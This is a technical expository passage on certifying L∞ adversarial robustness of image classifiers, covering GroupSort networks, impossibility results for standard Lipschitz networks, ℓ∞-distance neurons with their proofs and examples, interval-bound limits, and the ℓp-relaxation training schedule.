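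The limit applies to the product bound, not to ReLU networks themselves. A method by Raghunathan and colleagues bounds two layers together by checking every combination of active and inactive hidden units. In the network for |x|, the slope is 1 or −1 if one unit is active and 0 if both are, so the joint bound is exactly 1. Huster and colleagues obtained better certificates on MNIST this way. But checking every combination takes time exponential in the number of units, so the method approximates the worst case with semidefinite programming, a computationally demanding type of optimisation. The joint bound also becomes arbitrarily loose for functions that oscillate.

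### Replacing the activation with sorting

Anil and colleagues kept the product bound but changed the activation to GroupSort, which divides a layer's units into groups and sorts the values within each group. With groups of two, GroupSort is called MaxMin and outputs the larger and the smaller value of each pair. Sorting is 1-Lipschitz in the L∞ norm because if no value changes by more than ε, neither does the k-th largest value.

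Both examples now satisfy the constraint. For the absolute value, the hidden layer computes x and −x, MaxMin turns them into |x| and −|x|, and the output row (1, 0) selects the first. For the maximum, the hidden layer passes x₁ and x₂ unchanged, MaxMin sorts them, and the output row selects the larger. The absolute values in every row sum to 1, so the product bound equals the true Lipschitz constant.

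Anil and colleagues explain the improvement through the gradient. In a network of 1-Lipschitz layers, the gradient's norm cannot grow as it passes backwards through each layer. A function with slope 1 almost everywhere, such as |x|, therefore needs layers that preserve the norm. An inactive ReLU blocks the gradient, whereas sorting only reorders its entries. For the L2 norm, they prove that a network with constrained weights and increasing 1-Lipschitz activations applied to single units must be linear if its gradient has norm 1 almost everywhere. Zhang and colleagues say in their 2022 paper on Boolean functions that the proof extends to the L∞ norm with some effort.

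GroupSort networks are also universal in the sense that matters for certification. *Universal Lipschitz Approximation in Bounded Depth Neural Networks* (2019) requires a universal Lipschitz approximator to come arbitrarily close to any 1-Lipschitz function while remaining 1-Lipschitz itself. Ordinary approximation theorems lack that second condition, so the approximating network may have a huge constant. Anil and colleagues prove universality for GroupSort with a variant of the Stone–Weierstrass theorem. The argument needs two properties:

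1. For any two inputs, some network in the family matches the target function at both. In the L∞ norm, a linear function of the single coordinate in which the inputs differ most is enough.
2. The maximum and minimum of two networks in the family also belong to the family. Running both networks side by side and applying MaxMin to their outputs achieves this.

Combining many such two-point fits with maxima and minima brings the network as close to the target as desired. However, the theorem does not bound the size or depth the network needs, or show that gradient descent will find the right weights.

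### The MNIST result

Anil and colleagues trained classifiers on MNIST with L∞-constrained weights and a hinge loss, which penalises every rival class whose score comes within a chosen distance κ of the correct score. The results that later papers cite for this network are poor:

| ε | Accuracy on unaltered images | PGD accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 97.0% | 84.0% | 79.0% |
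| 0.3 | 97.0% | 34.0% | 2.0% |

At ε = 0.3, a classifier that always answers "one" would do better. Its certified accuracy would be about 11%, because about 11% of the test images are ones and its answer never changes. Interval bound propagation reaches 91.79% certified accuracy at the same ε.

The row for 0.3 first appears in the 2021 paper by Zhang and colleagues that introduced ℓ∞-distance neurons. A footnote there attributes it to two figures in the GroupSort paper, so the numbers were read off plots. They are all whole percentages and could easily be off by a point or so. The 2022 paper repeats them, adds the row for 0.1, and gives no training time for GroupSort, which suggests that nobody retrained the network for the comparison.

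The comparison also puts GroupSort at a disadvantage. Its network needs 2.9 million operations per image, compared with 82.7 million for the ℓ∞-distance net and 114 million for the network trained with interval bound propagation. GroupSort's accuracy is 97.0% in both rows, so both results may come from a single network, whereas the competing methods used a separately trained network for each ε. A larger GroupSort network trained for ε = 0.3 would probably have certified more than 2%, though these papers do not show how much more.

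Anil and colleagues state that a network with Lipschitz constant K is robust at ε if its margin exceeds Kε/2, but the correct threshold is 2Kε, four times as large. For the earlier classifier with scores x and −x, the stated condition certifies every ε below 0.4 at x = 0.1, although the decision boundary is only 0.1 away. If the experiments used the condition as printed, the correct certified accuracies are lower than those in the table.

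### Why a better activation is not enough

The gradient argument suggests that any activation that preserves the gradient norm should solve the problem. The absolute value preserves it because its slope is always 1 or −1. It also takes less computation than sorting because it acts on one unit at a time. In 2022, Neumayer and colleagues proved that a constrained network with suitable three-segment piecewise linear activations can approximate every 1-Lipschitz function of one variable. They left the case of several variables open.

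Zhang and colleagues proved the same year that the answer is no. Their theorems cover what they call standard Lipschitz networks, of any depth and width. These networks combine affine layers, including convolutions, with any 1-Lipschitz activations that act on single units. In each row of an affine layer's weight matrix, the absolute values of the weights sum to at most 1.

The test problems are Boolean datasets, in which every input is a list of d zeros and ones. Any two different inputs are at L∞ distance 1. A classifier that compares the distances to the nearest example of each class is 1-Lipschitz and has a margin of 1 on every example, so it certifies a radius of 1/2. The labels come from a symmetric Boolean function, which depends only on how many entries are 1. Examples are OR (at least one), AND (all), majority and parity.

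For every such function that is not constant, there is a dataset on which no standard Lipschitz network can certify all examples at a radius above 1/(2d). For MNIST images, which have 784 inputs, this limit is about 0.0006. The bound is exact, because a one-layer network with a specially shaped activation reaches it. For OR and AND, the dataset needs only d + 1 examples.

The short proof for OR pairs the all-zero input, labeled 0, with each of the d inputs that contain a single 1, all labeled 1.

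1. A unit with weights w changes by at most |w_i| between the two members of pair i, since only coordinate i differs and the activation cannot enlarge the change. The absolute weights sum to at most 1, so the unit's changes over all d pairs also sum to at most 1.
2. The same limit holds for every later layer. For any set of pairs, add up the absolute changes of each unit over the pairs. The largest of these totals cannot increase from one layer to the next, because a row with absolute sum 1 can only average the totals below it.
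3. Each class score therefore changes by at most 1 in total over the d pairs, and the two scores together by at most 2. In at least one pair, their combined change is at most 2/d.
4. To classify both members of that pair correctly, the lead has to switch from one class to the other. The margins at the two ends add up to at most 2/d, so one of them is at most 1/d, and half of that is 1/(2d).

This argument also proves the earlier claim about the maximum of two numbers. The maximum changes by 1 on each pair, for a total of 2, and a network whose norms multiply to k can produce a total of at most k, so k must be at least 2. For the maximum of d numbers, k must be at least d.

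On this dataset, even an L2 certificate converted to L∞ gives a much larger radius. The function max_i x_i − 1/2 separates the classes, is 1-Lipschitz in the L2 norm, and can be computed by an L2-constrained network that applies the rotation described above to one pair of values after another. It certifies an L2 radius of 1/2. Dividing by √784 = 28 converts this to an L∞ radius of about 0.018, which is 28 times the limit for standard L∞ networks.

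The limit of 1/(2d) does not apply to MNIST, because real images do not have OR labels and two different digits usually differ in many pixels. But the totals in step 2 do give a limit for real data. Suppose we pair up images from two classes, average the absolute difference at each pixel over all pairs, and call the largest of these averages m. If a standard Lipschitz network classifies all these images correctly, their average certified radius is at most m/2. For 1-Lipschitz functions in general, the limit is half the average of each pair's largest difference, which can be much higher because the largest difference may occur at a different pixel in each pair. This is probably true of handwritten fours and nines, which differ mainly in a few strokes whose position varies from writer to writer.

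### The result in two dimensions

The failure does not require many inputs. Zhang and colleagues also show that a standard Lipschitz network that tries to approximate the k-th largest of d numbers between 0 and 1 must be wrong by at least

1/2 − 1/(2d)

at some point. For the maximum of two numbers, the error is at least 1/4. The network's output can change by a total of at most 1 over the two steps from (0, 0) to (1, 0) and from (0, 0) to (0, 1), so it changes by at most 1/2 on one of them. The maximum changes by 1 on both, and the missing 1/2 has to appear as an error of at least 1/4 at one end of the step.

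The linear function 1/4 + (x₁ + x₂)/2 already achieves this, since it is never off by more than 1/4. Nonlinear layers therefore cannot reduce the worst-case error. As d grows, the minimum error approaches 1/2, the error of a network that always outputs 1/2.

These results show that the limitation comes from the constraint on each row of weights, because a limited total weight must be divided among the inputs before their values are known. Anil and colleagues attributed it to activations that lose part of the gradient, but the theorems also hold for the absolute value, which loses none.

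### Order statistics and the depth they need

An order statistic is the k-th largest entry of a vector, such as the maximum, minimum or median. Its entire budget goes to a single input, but the data determine which one. In the OR example, the maximum changes by the full amount whichever coordinate becomes 1, so its changes over the d pairs sum to d instead of 1. It is still 1-Lipschitz, because an attacker who changes every input by ε can change the maximum by at most ε.

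Order statistics also match the Boolean functions that standard networks fail on. On inputs of zeros and ones, the k-th largest entry is 1 exactly when at least k inputs are 1. The maximum is therefore OR, the minimum is AND, and the median is essentially the majority function. A layer that sorts all its inputs outputs all of these.

MaxMin compares only two values at a time, so it needs many layers to find the maximum of a long list. Each MaxMin activation can at most double the total change in the proof above, and a network with M layers has M − 1 of them. Zhang and colleagues prove that such a network cannot approximate any order statistic of d inputs unless M exceeds log₂ d, and that at smaller depths its worst error is at least

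1/2 − 2^(M−2)/d.

Computing the maximum of the 784 pixels in an MNIST image requires at least 11 layers. With four layers, the most that earlier experiments used, the error is at least 0.495, barely better than that of a constant output. Some Boolean functions need a depth proportional to d. This is because on Boolean data a MaxMin network can compute no more than a circuit of two-input AND and OR gates with negation, and most functions of d variables need exponentially many such gates. These limits are consistent with the universality theorem, which allows any depth.

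Zhang and colleagues regard this lack of depth as the main reason for the 2.0% on MNIST. Their explanation fits the result, but no experiment separates the effect of depth from that of the network's small size, and a digit classifier may not need the maximum of all 784 pixels. An obvious test would be to use deeper MaxMin networks, but earlier work found them difficult to train.

Larger groups reduce the depth. *Approximating Lipschitz continuous functions with GroupSort neural networks* (2020) constructs networks that approximate 1-Lipschitz functions of one variable on [0, 1]. For an error of at most 0.01, groups of two need a depth of 15 and a size of up to 16,383, while groups of ten need a depth of 5 and a size of up to 1,111. However, sorting large groups is slow, and Anil and colleagues found that networks that sort a whole layer are often harder to train than MaxMin networks. All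 units in a group also share one sorting operation, so adjusting a bias to suit one output can disturb the others. Each ℓ∞-distance neuron takes its own maximum over all of its inputs, so it needs no sorting and shares no operation with other neurons.

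## Building and certifying a network of ℓ∞-distance neurons

An ℓ∞-distance neuron stores a weight vector w and a bias b. Its output is the L∞ distance between its input x and w, plus the bias:

u(x) = ‖x − w‖∞ + b = max_i |x_i − w_i| + b.

With w = (0.1, 0.8) and b = 0, the input (0.2, 0.4) gives max(0.1, 0.4) = 0.4. The second coordinate determines the output, so small changes to the first leave it at 0.4. An ordinary neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the products and applies an activation. A distance neuron needs no multiplication, and it needs no separate activation because the distance is already a nonlinear function of the input.

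### From one neuron to a network

The neurons of a layer all read the same vector, and each has its own weights and bias. Write x⁽⁰⁾ for the image and x⁽ˡ⁾ for the output of layer l. Neuron i of that layer then computes

x_i⁽ˡ⁾ = ‖x⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾ − w⁽ˡ,ⁱ⁾‖∞ + b_i⁽ˡ⁾.

The last layer has one neuron per class, and its outputs serve as the class scores.

The literature has two sign conventions for these scores. *Towards Certifying ℓ∞ Robustness*, which introduced the neuron, negates the last layer's outputs, so that a small distance means a high score. *Boosting the Certified Robustness of L-infinity Distance Nets* uses them unchanged. Negating every score doesn't affect the Lipschitz constant, so both conventions allow the same certificate, but the same classifier needs different weights under each. Everything below uses the unnegated outputs, except the generalization bound at the end, which concerns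 a network with a single output.

### Why the network is 1-Lipschitz

Take one neuron and two inputs x and x′. By the triangle inequality, ‖x − w‖∞ is at most ‖x − x′‖∞ + ‖x′ − w‖∞, and the same holds with x and x′ exchanged. The bias cancels in the difference, so

|u(x) − u(x′)| ≤ ‖x − x′‖∞.

Every neuron in a layer satisfies this bound, so the largest change among the layer's outputs does too. That largest change is the L∞ norm of the change in the output vector, so the layer is 1-Lipschitz in the L∞ norm. A perturbation of size ε in the image changes the first layer's outputs by at most ε, these change the second layer's outputs by at most ε, and so on up to the scores. The certified radius is therefore half the margin, and computing it takes one forward pass. The proof also covers convolutional layers, in which each neuron takes input from only a patch of the previous layer.

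The proof holds for any w and b, so a distance neuron is always 1-Lipschitz and training needs no projection. These networks are hard to train because each neuron's gradient with respect to its input is sparse, with a single nonzero entry of 1 or −1 wherever one coordinate has the largest difference.

Distances with a finite p do not give this guarantee. By the same triangle inequality, a neuron that outputs ‖x − w‖_p is 1-Lipschitz with respect to the ℓp norm, but a layer of such neurons may not be. If m neurons each change by t, the ℓp norm of the change in the layer's output is m^(1/p)·t, so two identical Euclidean neurons can lengthen a perturbation by a factor of √2. Measuring the perturbation in the L∞ norm doesn't help, because a single neuron can then amplify it. For w = (0, 0), moving the input from (1, 1) to (1.1, 1.1) changes each coordinate by 0.1 but raises the Euclidean distance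 by about 0.141. A layer of ℓp-distance neurons with d inputs has the L∞ Lipschitz constant d^(1/p), which approaches 1 only as p goes to infinity.

### A network with two training points

Suppose the inputs have two coordinates, class A has its only training point at (0.1, 0.8), and class B has its only training point at (0.9, 0.3). The hidden layer has two neurons with zero bias, and each stores one of these points as its weights. For the input (0.2, 0.7), the hidden outputs are

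h_A = max(0.1, 0.1) = 0.1 and h_B = max(0.7, 0.4) = 0.7.

The output neuron for class A has weights (3.6, 0), the one for class B has weights (0, 3.6), and both have bias −3.6. The scores are

A: max(|0.1 − 3.6|, |0.7 − 0|) − 3.6 = 3.5 − 3.6 = −0.1,

B: max(|0.1 − 0|, |0.7 − 3.6|) − 3.6 = 2.9 − 3.6 = −0.7.

The weight of 3.6 is so large that its coordinate always gives the maximum. The bias then cancels the 3.6, so each score is minus the hidden neuron's output, which is the distance to that class's training point. The network therefore predicts the class of the nearer point. The margin is 0.6, so the certified radius is 0.3.

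An attacker who raises the first coordinate by 0.3 reaches (0.5, 0.7), which is 0.4 away from both training points. The scores tie at −0.4, and raising the coordinate any further changes the prediction to B, so half the margin is the exact robust radius for this input.

| Input | Distance to A | Distance to B | Margin of A | Half the margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.2, 0.7) | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
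| (0.5, 0.7) | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 | 0 |
| (0.51, 0.7) | 0.41 | 0.40 | −0.01 | none, since B wins |
| (0, 0.8) | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.40 |

The last row shows that the certified radius can also be smaller than the distance to the nearest tie. From (0, 0.8), the nearest tie is at (0.45, 0.35), a perturbation of 0.45, but the certified radius is only 0.40. To get closer to B, the attacker has to raise the first coordinate, which at first also brings the input closer to A. The distance to A therefore grows by only 0.35 overall, while the Lipschitz bound has to allow for an increase of 0.45.

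### Copying, negating and taking a maximum

A zero weight removes an input from an ordinary neuron but not from a distance neuron, because |x_i − 0| is still included in the maximum. As in the example, we can instead give the wanted input a weight so far away that its distance is always the largest. If every input lies between −C and C, a bias of −2C and the weights in the following table produce some useful functions. Unlisted weights are zero.

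| Weights | Output |
|---|---|
| w_j = −2C | x_j |
| w_j = 2C | −x_j |
| w_j = w_k = −2C | the larger of x_j and x_k |
| w_j = w_k = 2C | minus the smaller of x_j and x_k |

For example, let C = 1 and the input be (0.3, −0.8). The weights (−2, 0) give max(2.3, 0.8) − 2 = 0.3, which is the first entry of the input. Changing a weight slightly adds a constant to the corresponding entry before the neuron takes the maximum.

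Distance neurons avoid the limits on constrained affine layers for these functions. A MaxMin network needs at least 11 layers to compute the largest of 784 pixel values, but a single distance neuron can compute it with all weights set to zero, because pixel values are never negative and ‖x‖∞ is therefore the largest of them.

Three distance neurons are enough to classify the OR dataset, on which standard Lipschitz networks can certify a radius of at most 1/(2d). The hidden neuron computes h, the largest of the d inputs. One output neuron computes |h − 0| = h as the score for the label 1, and the other computes |h − 1| = 1 − h as the score for the label 0. The all-zero input gets the scores 0 and 1, and every input with a single 1 gets the scores 1 and 0. The margin is 1 on every example, which certifies a radius of 1/2 for every d.

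### Approximating any 1-Lipschitz function

In *Towards Certifying ℓ∞ Robustness*, Zhang and colleagues use the same building blocks to prove a universality theorem. For any function f of d inputs that is 1-Lipschitz in the L∞ norm on a bounded domain, and any error e > 0, some ℓ∞-distance net with at most d + 2 neurons per layer stays within e of f everywhere on the domain.

A well-known proof for narrow ReLU networks adds up many small bumps, one for each point of a grid. That doesn't work here, because a sum of 1-Lipschitz functions can have a larger Lipschitz constant. A maximum of 1-Lipschitz functions is always 1-Lipschitz, so Zhang and colleagues use a maximum of pyramids instead. They cover the domain with grid points z at a spacing of e/2 and give each one the function

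f(z) − ‖x − z‖∞.

This is a pyramid with its peak at z, where it touches f, and it falls off at the greatest rate that a 1-Lipschitz function allows. Two short arguments show that the maximum of all the pyramids is close to f:

1. No pyramid rises above f. Since f is 1-Lipschitz, f(x) is at least f(z) − ‖x − z‖∞.
2. At every x, some pyramid comes close to f. A grid point z lies within e/2 of x, so its pyramid has a height of at least f(z) − e/2 there. Because f(z) is at least f(x) − e/2, that height is at least f(x) − e.

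This maximum can be computed with d + 2 neurons per layer. In every layer, d neurons copy the input forward. Another neuron computes the distance to the current grid point, which is the largest of the 2d numbers x_i − z_i and z_i − x_i, by including one more of these numbers in a running maximum at each layer. The last neuron stores the height of the highest pyramid so far and compares it with each new one. A single neuron can't compute the whole distance at once because it would also take the previous layer's distance and height neurons as inputs and couldn't exclude them.

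The resulting network is narrow but extremely deep. With two inputs between 0 and 1 and an error of 0.1, the grid has 21 × 21 = 441 points, and the network needs about four layers for each point, or roughly 1,800 in all. With the 784 inputs of an MNIST image, a grid with the same spacing has more than 10^1036 points. The theorem shows that the architecture can approximate any 1-Lipschitz function, but it does not give a useful estimate of how large a classifier needs to be.

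### Certifying every training image

A classifier needs large margins only at the images it has to classify, and achieving that takes far fewer neurons. The *Boosting* paper calls a dataset r-separated if any two examples with different labels are more than 2r apart in L∞ distance. If two such examples were closer than 2r, their boxes of radius r would overlap, so no classifier could be robust at radius r on both.

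In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020), Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues found the values of r for MNIST and CIFAR-10, 0.369 and 0.106, by exhaustively searching the training sets. SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, does not pass this test as it stands. Yang and colleagues found one image that appears twice with different labels, and another that is mostly noise. Removing three of the 73,257 examples raised the smallest distance between classes to 0.094, enough for ε = 8/255.

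For every r-separated dataset with n examples, Zhang and colleagues construct a two-layer ℓ∞-distance net with n hidden neurons that certifies all n examples at ε = r. It is the two-point network on a larger scale. Hidden neuron i stores example x_i. The output neuron for class j has weight C for every hidden neuron whose example belongs to class j, weight 0 for the others, and bias −C. The constant C is four times the largest absolute entry in the dataset, which explains the 3.6 in the example. The proof has three steps:

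1. When the input is a training example, hidden neuron i outputs its distance h_i to x_i. No two examples are further apart than twice the largest entry, so h_i is at most C/2.
2. In the output neuron for class j, the examples of that class contribute C − h_i, which is at least C/2, and all others contribute at most C/2. The maximum is therefore C minus the smallest distance to class j. Adding the bias leaves minus that distance.
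3. The score of the correct class is 0, because the network has stored the example itself. Every other score is below −2r, so the margin exceeds 2r and the certified radius exceeds r.

The third step depends on the unnegated convention, in which one output neuron gives minus the smallest distance. If the last layer is negated, the construction needs another layer to reverse the sign.

This network has a practical size. When it stores the 60,000 training images of MNIST, it needs about 48 million operations per input image, fewer than the 83 million of the distance net that Zhang and colleagues trained on MNIST. When it stores the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, it needs about 154 million, more than the 121 million of the distance net trained on CIFAR-10. The *Boosting* paper also describes a deeper version, in which L layers share the n stored examples.

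### Interval bounds on three points

Zhang and colleagues conclude from this theorem that distance nets have a fundamental advantage over conventional networks (affine layers with activations) certified with interval bound propagation. They rely on an impossibility theorem that Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021) prove in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*.

The theorem concerns three points on a line, −2, 0 and 2, with the labels −1, +1 and −1. The sign of the network's single output is the prediction. Neighbouring points are 2 apart, so a perfect classifier withstands every perturbation of size ε below 1. Mirman and colleagues prove that there is no ReLU network for which interval bounds confirm the correct sign at all three points for every such ε.

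For example, the network 1 − relu(x) − relu(−x) computes 1 − |x|, which changes sign exactly at −1 and 1, so its predictions are as robust as possible. For inputs between −ε and ε, interval bounds place each ReLU between 0 and ε, which gives a lower bound of 1 − 2ε on the output. The certificate at 0 therefore fails once ε reaches 1/2. The bound is loose because it combines the ranges of the two ReLUs as if they were independent, although the two are never positive at the same time.

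Better ReLU networks move the failure closer to 1 but do not remove it. A network that is correct for every ε below 1 must, by continuity, output 0 at both −1 and 1. Mirman and colleagues show that if a ReLU network gives two different points the same output, the interval bounds of some smaller box strictly between them include that output. Here, some box inside (−1, 1) therefore has bounds that include 0. For ε slightly below 1, [−ε, ε] contains that box, so the certificate at 0 fails.

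Two years earlier, the same three researchers had published a result that seems to contradict this one. In *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks*, Baader, Mirman and Vechev (2019) show how to construct, for any continuous function on a closed and bounded domain and any tolerance, a ReLU network whose interval bounds on every box match the function's true range up to that tolerance. For example, with ε = 0.99, the function 1 − |x| is at least 0.01 on the box around 0 and at most −0.01 on the boxes around −2 and 2, so a network that matches it with a tolerance of 0.005 is certifiable at all three points. For ε = 0.999, a tolerance of 0.0005 is enough, but this requires a different network. The two theorems are compatible because a suitable network exists for each ε below 1, but no single network works for all of them.

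This weakens the claimed advantage considerably. The nearest-neighbour theorem is about one fixed radius r, with classes strictly more than 2r apart, and under these conditions interval bounds can also certify every example. A ReLU network with two hidden layers is enough:

1. For each training example x_i and each coordinate k, two ReLUs compute how far the input lies outside the box of radius r around x_i. They are relu(x_k − x_ik − r) and relu(x_ik − x_k − r), where x_ik is coordinate k of x_i. Let S_i be the sum of these 2d values.
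2. One further ReLU per example computes relu(1 − M·S_i) for a large constant M.
3. The score of each class is the sum of these values over its examples.

On the box of radius r around x_i, the interval bounds for all the ReLUs in step 1 are 0, so the unit for x_i equals 1. At every point in the box around an example of another class, some coordinate differs from that of x_i by more than r. The lower bound on S_i is then positive, and if M is large enough, the unit for x_i is 0. The correct class therefore scores at least 1 and all others score 0, so interval bounds certify the whole training set. M must be at least 1/(s − 2r), where s is the smallest separation between examples of different classes, which is about 6.7 for CIFAR-10 at r = 8/255. As r approaches s/2, M grows without limit, which agrees with the impossibility theorem.

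A single distance net still has the smaller advantage of certifying each example up to half its distance from the nearest example of another class, without a choice of ε in advance. Depth also matters. Mirman and colleagues consider points 2 apart with alternating labels and show that no ReLU network with a single hidden layer is certifiable at radius α on ⌈2/α⌉ + 5 of them. At α = 1/2, such a network already fails on nine points, whereas a two-layer distance net can certify any number. The comparison somewhat favours the distance net, because its output layer also takes a maximum and so does more than an affine output layer.

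The impossibility proof covers ReLU, and Mirman and colleagues say it extends to other monotone activations but not to the absolute value. A conventional network that computes 1 − |x| with an absolute value unit has exact interval bounds on all three boxes, so it solves the three-point problem for every ε below 1. An absolute value unit with a single input is an ℓ∞-distance neuron. Mirman and colleagues report that in preliminary experiments such activations made networks no easier to train or certify.

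ReLU networks face a further obstacle with functions of several variables. Baader, Müller and colleagues (2023) showed in *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* that some methods bound each neuron more tightly than intervals do, but even the most precise of those that treat neurons one at a time cannot exactly analyse any ReLU network that expresses multivariate, convex, monotone piecewise linear functions, such as the maximum of two numbers. When a distance neuron computes that maximum, its exact bounds are simply the maximum of the two lower bounds and the maximum of the two upper bounds. But a certificate needs only the correct sign, for which approximate bounds are often enough, so experiments are needed to tell whether distance nets certify more images than ReLU networks.

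### From training images to new ones

The nearest-neighbour network certifies a training image because it has stored that image, so the image's distance to the correct class is zero. For a new image, let a be the distance to the nearest training image of its own class and b the distance to the nearest one of any other class. The margin is b − a, and the network certifies the image at ε only if b − a > 2ε.

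Separation between classes guarantees only that b is not too small. Yang and colleagues found that every CIFAR-10 test image is at least 0.220 away from all training images of other classes. For an image at this distance, a certificate at 8/255 requires a to be below 0.157, so some training image of the same class would have to be within 40 brightness steps of it at each of the 3,072 values. Two photographs of different cats will rarely be that close, since a single bright spot on a dark background can exceed the limit. Yang and colleagues caution that their measurements do not imply perfect robustness on the underlying distribution. Their existence proof uses the distance to all possible images of a class, which no finite training set provides.

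The theorem also holds for meaningless labels. If someone assigned the ten CIFAR-10 labels at random, the training set would still be r-separated for some positive r, as long as it contains no exact duplicates. The network would certify every training image at that r but label only about 10% of new images correctly.

In *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, Prach and Lampert (2024) construct a problem in which this failure is almost complete. Each input has many coordinates that are randomly +1 or −1, and an arbitrary rule assigns a label to each combination. One last coordinate reveals the label, but its values are so small that an attacker can erase it. A classifier that uses only this coordinate is always right on unaltered inputs. A robust classifier also exists, but learning it means learning the arbitrary rule, and the number of combinations is at least 64 times the number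 of training examples. Averaged over all such rules, every learning algorithm has a robust accuracy below 51%, compared with 50% for guessing.

On this problem, the nearest-neighbour network certifies every training input at every radius below 1, because training inputs with different labels are 2 apart. A combination that did not occur in training is also at distance 2 from every training input, so both classes receive the score −2 and the margin is 0. The network can therefore certify only combinations that occurred in training, which are at most one in 64.

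Prach and Lampert also prove that enough data would solve the problem. If the inputs lie between 0 and 1 and some classifier is robust at L∞ radius δ, then nearest-neighbour classification has an average robust accuracy of at least 99% at δ/2, given

n ≥ 37 · ⌈1/δ⌉^d

training examples. For CIFAR-10 at 8/255, δ is 16/255 and this number is about 10^3700. Real images are far more regular than the worst case, so the actual requirement is certainly much smaller, but the theorem gives no way to estimate it. In experiments on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with L2 robustness, Prach and Lampert found that Lipschitz networks can fit their training data robustly, and that the amount of training data is the main factor in robust performance on new images.

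In *Towards Certifying ℓ∞ Robustness*, Zhang and colleagues offer a guarantee for new images that depends on the size of the network. It covers two classes, labelled y = 1 and y = −1, and a distance net with a single output g(x) whose sign is the prediction. Let L be the depth, W the width, which must be at least the number of inputs, and n the number of training examples. With high probability, for every r > 0 and every δ between 0 and 1,

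robust test error at r ≤ (share of training examples with y·g(x) ≤ r + δ) + Õ(L·W² / (δ√n)) + smaller terms,

where Õ leaves out constants and logarithms. The proof combines a Lipschitz argument with standard learning theory:

1. If y·g(x) > r, no perturbation of size r can change the sign of g. The robust test error is therefore at most the share of new examples with y·g(x) ≤ r.
2. A known margin bound relates this share to the corresponding share of training examples, with δ as a safety allowance. The price is a term that grows with the number of different functions the network can represent.
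3. To limit that number, Zhang and colleagues replace each distance neuron with a small ReLU network that computes the same function, and apply a known bound for ReLU networks.

For general 1-Lipschitz functions, the corresponding error term shrinks only as n^(−1/d), so halving it takes 2^d times as many examples. In the new bound, the term shrinks as 1/√n, so halving it takes four times as many. Zhang and colleagues describe the bound as independent of the input dimension d. Its formula does not contain d, but the bound still depends on d indirectly because W must be at least d.

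The bound is vacuous for the networks they trained. With 6 layers, a width of 5,120 and 50,000 images, the network-size term is about 700,000 even at δ = 1, while an error rate cannot exceed 1. Reducing this term to 1 would take about 2.5 × 10^16 images. The bound is even less useful for the nearest-neighbour network, whose width equals the number of training examples, n. The size term then grows as n^1.5, so more data weakens the guarantee.

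## Training with sparse gradients: the relaxation to ℓp distance

Training an ℓ∞-distance net by gradient descent works badly when the net uses the L∞ distance directly. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, Zhang and colleagues reached a certified accuracy of 7.02% with direct training, less than the 10% that a classifier gets by giving every image the same label. The same network reached 32.56% when they trained it with ℓp distances, starting at p = 8 and raising p until the ℓp distance almost equalled the L∞ distance. They introduced this relaxation, along with several smaller measures, in *Towards Certifying ℓ∞ Robustness*.

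### One nonzero entry per neuron

Suppose a neuron has four inputs and the differences x − w are (0.5, −0.4, 0.2, 0.1). The L∞ distance is 0.5. Its gradient with respect to the input is (1, 0, 0, 0), and its gradient with respect to the weights is (−1, 0, 0, 0), so a training step changes only the first weight. The second difference is almost as large in magnitude, but it doesn't affect the gradient. If training shrinks the first difference below 0.4, the gradient with respect to the input jumps to (0, −1, 0, 0).

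Gradients are far sparser in a deep network because they pass back through every layer. Zhang and colleagues trained with a hinge loss that depends on only two scores, those of the correct class and the highest-scoring wrong class. The gradient of each score reaches only one unit in each layer below, and finally a single pixel value. In a network with six layers, one image therefore affects at most 2 × 6 = 12 of about 121 million weights. One pass through the 50,000 training images, called an epoch, affects at most 600,000 weights, or about 0.5% of the total.

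This count ignores the normalization described below, which links the images in a batch, but it still agrees with what Zhang and colleagues observed. When they trained the network directly from random weights, fewer than 1% of its parameters changed in an epoch.

### The gradient of an ℓp distance

Let z = x − w. For finite p, the ℓp distance ‖z‖_p is the p-th root of the sum of |z_i|^p, and its gradient with respect to x_i is

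sign(z_i) · (|z_i| / ‖z‖_p)^(p−1).

For the four differences above and p = 8, the distance is 0.510 and the gradient is (0.87, −0.18, 0.0014, 0.00001). The second weight now receives about a fifth as much gradient as the first. The table shows how this changes with p. Its last column gives how large a difference must be, as a fraction of the largest one, to receive at least 1% of the largest one's gradient.

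| p | Distance | Gradient with respect to the input | Size needed for 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.678 | (0.74, −0.59, 0.29, 0.15) | 1% |
| 8 | 0.510 | (0.87, −0.18, 0.0014, 0.00001) | 52% |
| 32 | 0.500 | (0.999, −0.001, about 0, about 0) | 86% |
| 100 | 0.500 | (1, −2.5 × 10⁻¹⁰, about 0, about 0) | 95% |
| 1000 | 0.500 | (1, about 0, about 0, about 0) | 99.5% |
| ∞ | 0.500 | (1, 0, 0, 0) | 100% |

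A small p gives more weights a useful gradient, but only p = ∞ makes the network 1-Lipschitz in the L∞ norm, so training has to end with p set to ∞.

Switching directly from p = 8 to p = ∞ would change the network too much. With 5,120 inputs, the ℓ8 distance can be up to 2.9 times the L∞ distance, so weights that suit p = 8 may not suit p = ∞. The ℓ1000 distance exceeds the L∞ distance by at most 0.9%, so switching from p = 1000 to p = ∞ changes each layer only slightly.

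### The 2021 recipe

For CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues used a fully connected network with six layers. Each of the five hidden layers has 5,120 neurons, and the output layer has ten. They trained it on batches of 512 images, with random crops and horizontal flips, using Adam, an optimizer that adjusts the step for each weight to the recent size of its gradient. The procedure is:

1. Replace every L∞ distance in the network with an ℓp distance and set p = 8.
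2. Train for 100 epochs at a learning rate of 0.02.
3. Train for 650 epochs while raising p exponentially from 8 to 1000, a little at each training step. Lower the learning rate along a cosine curve.
4. Set p = ∞ and train for another 50 epochs as the learning rate falls to zero.
5. Certify the resulting network with half the margin.

The MNIST network has five layers, and its three training phases last 50, 300 and 50 epochs. An epoch on CIFAR-10 took 19.7 seconds on a single RTX 3090 graphics card, so all 800 epochs take about four and a half hours.

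Under this schedule, p doubles about every 93 epochs and passes 100 around epoch 440. If p rose linearly instead, it would pass 100 after only 60 epochs of the second phase, and most of the training would use very sparse gradients. By the time p becomes infinite, the learning rate has fallen to about 0.00025, or 1/80 of its initial value, so the last phase can make only small corrections to the weights learned at finite p.

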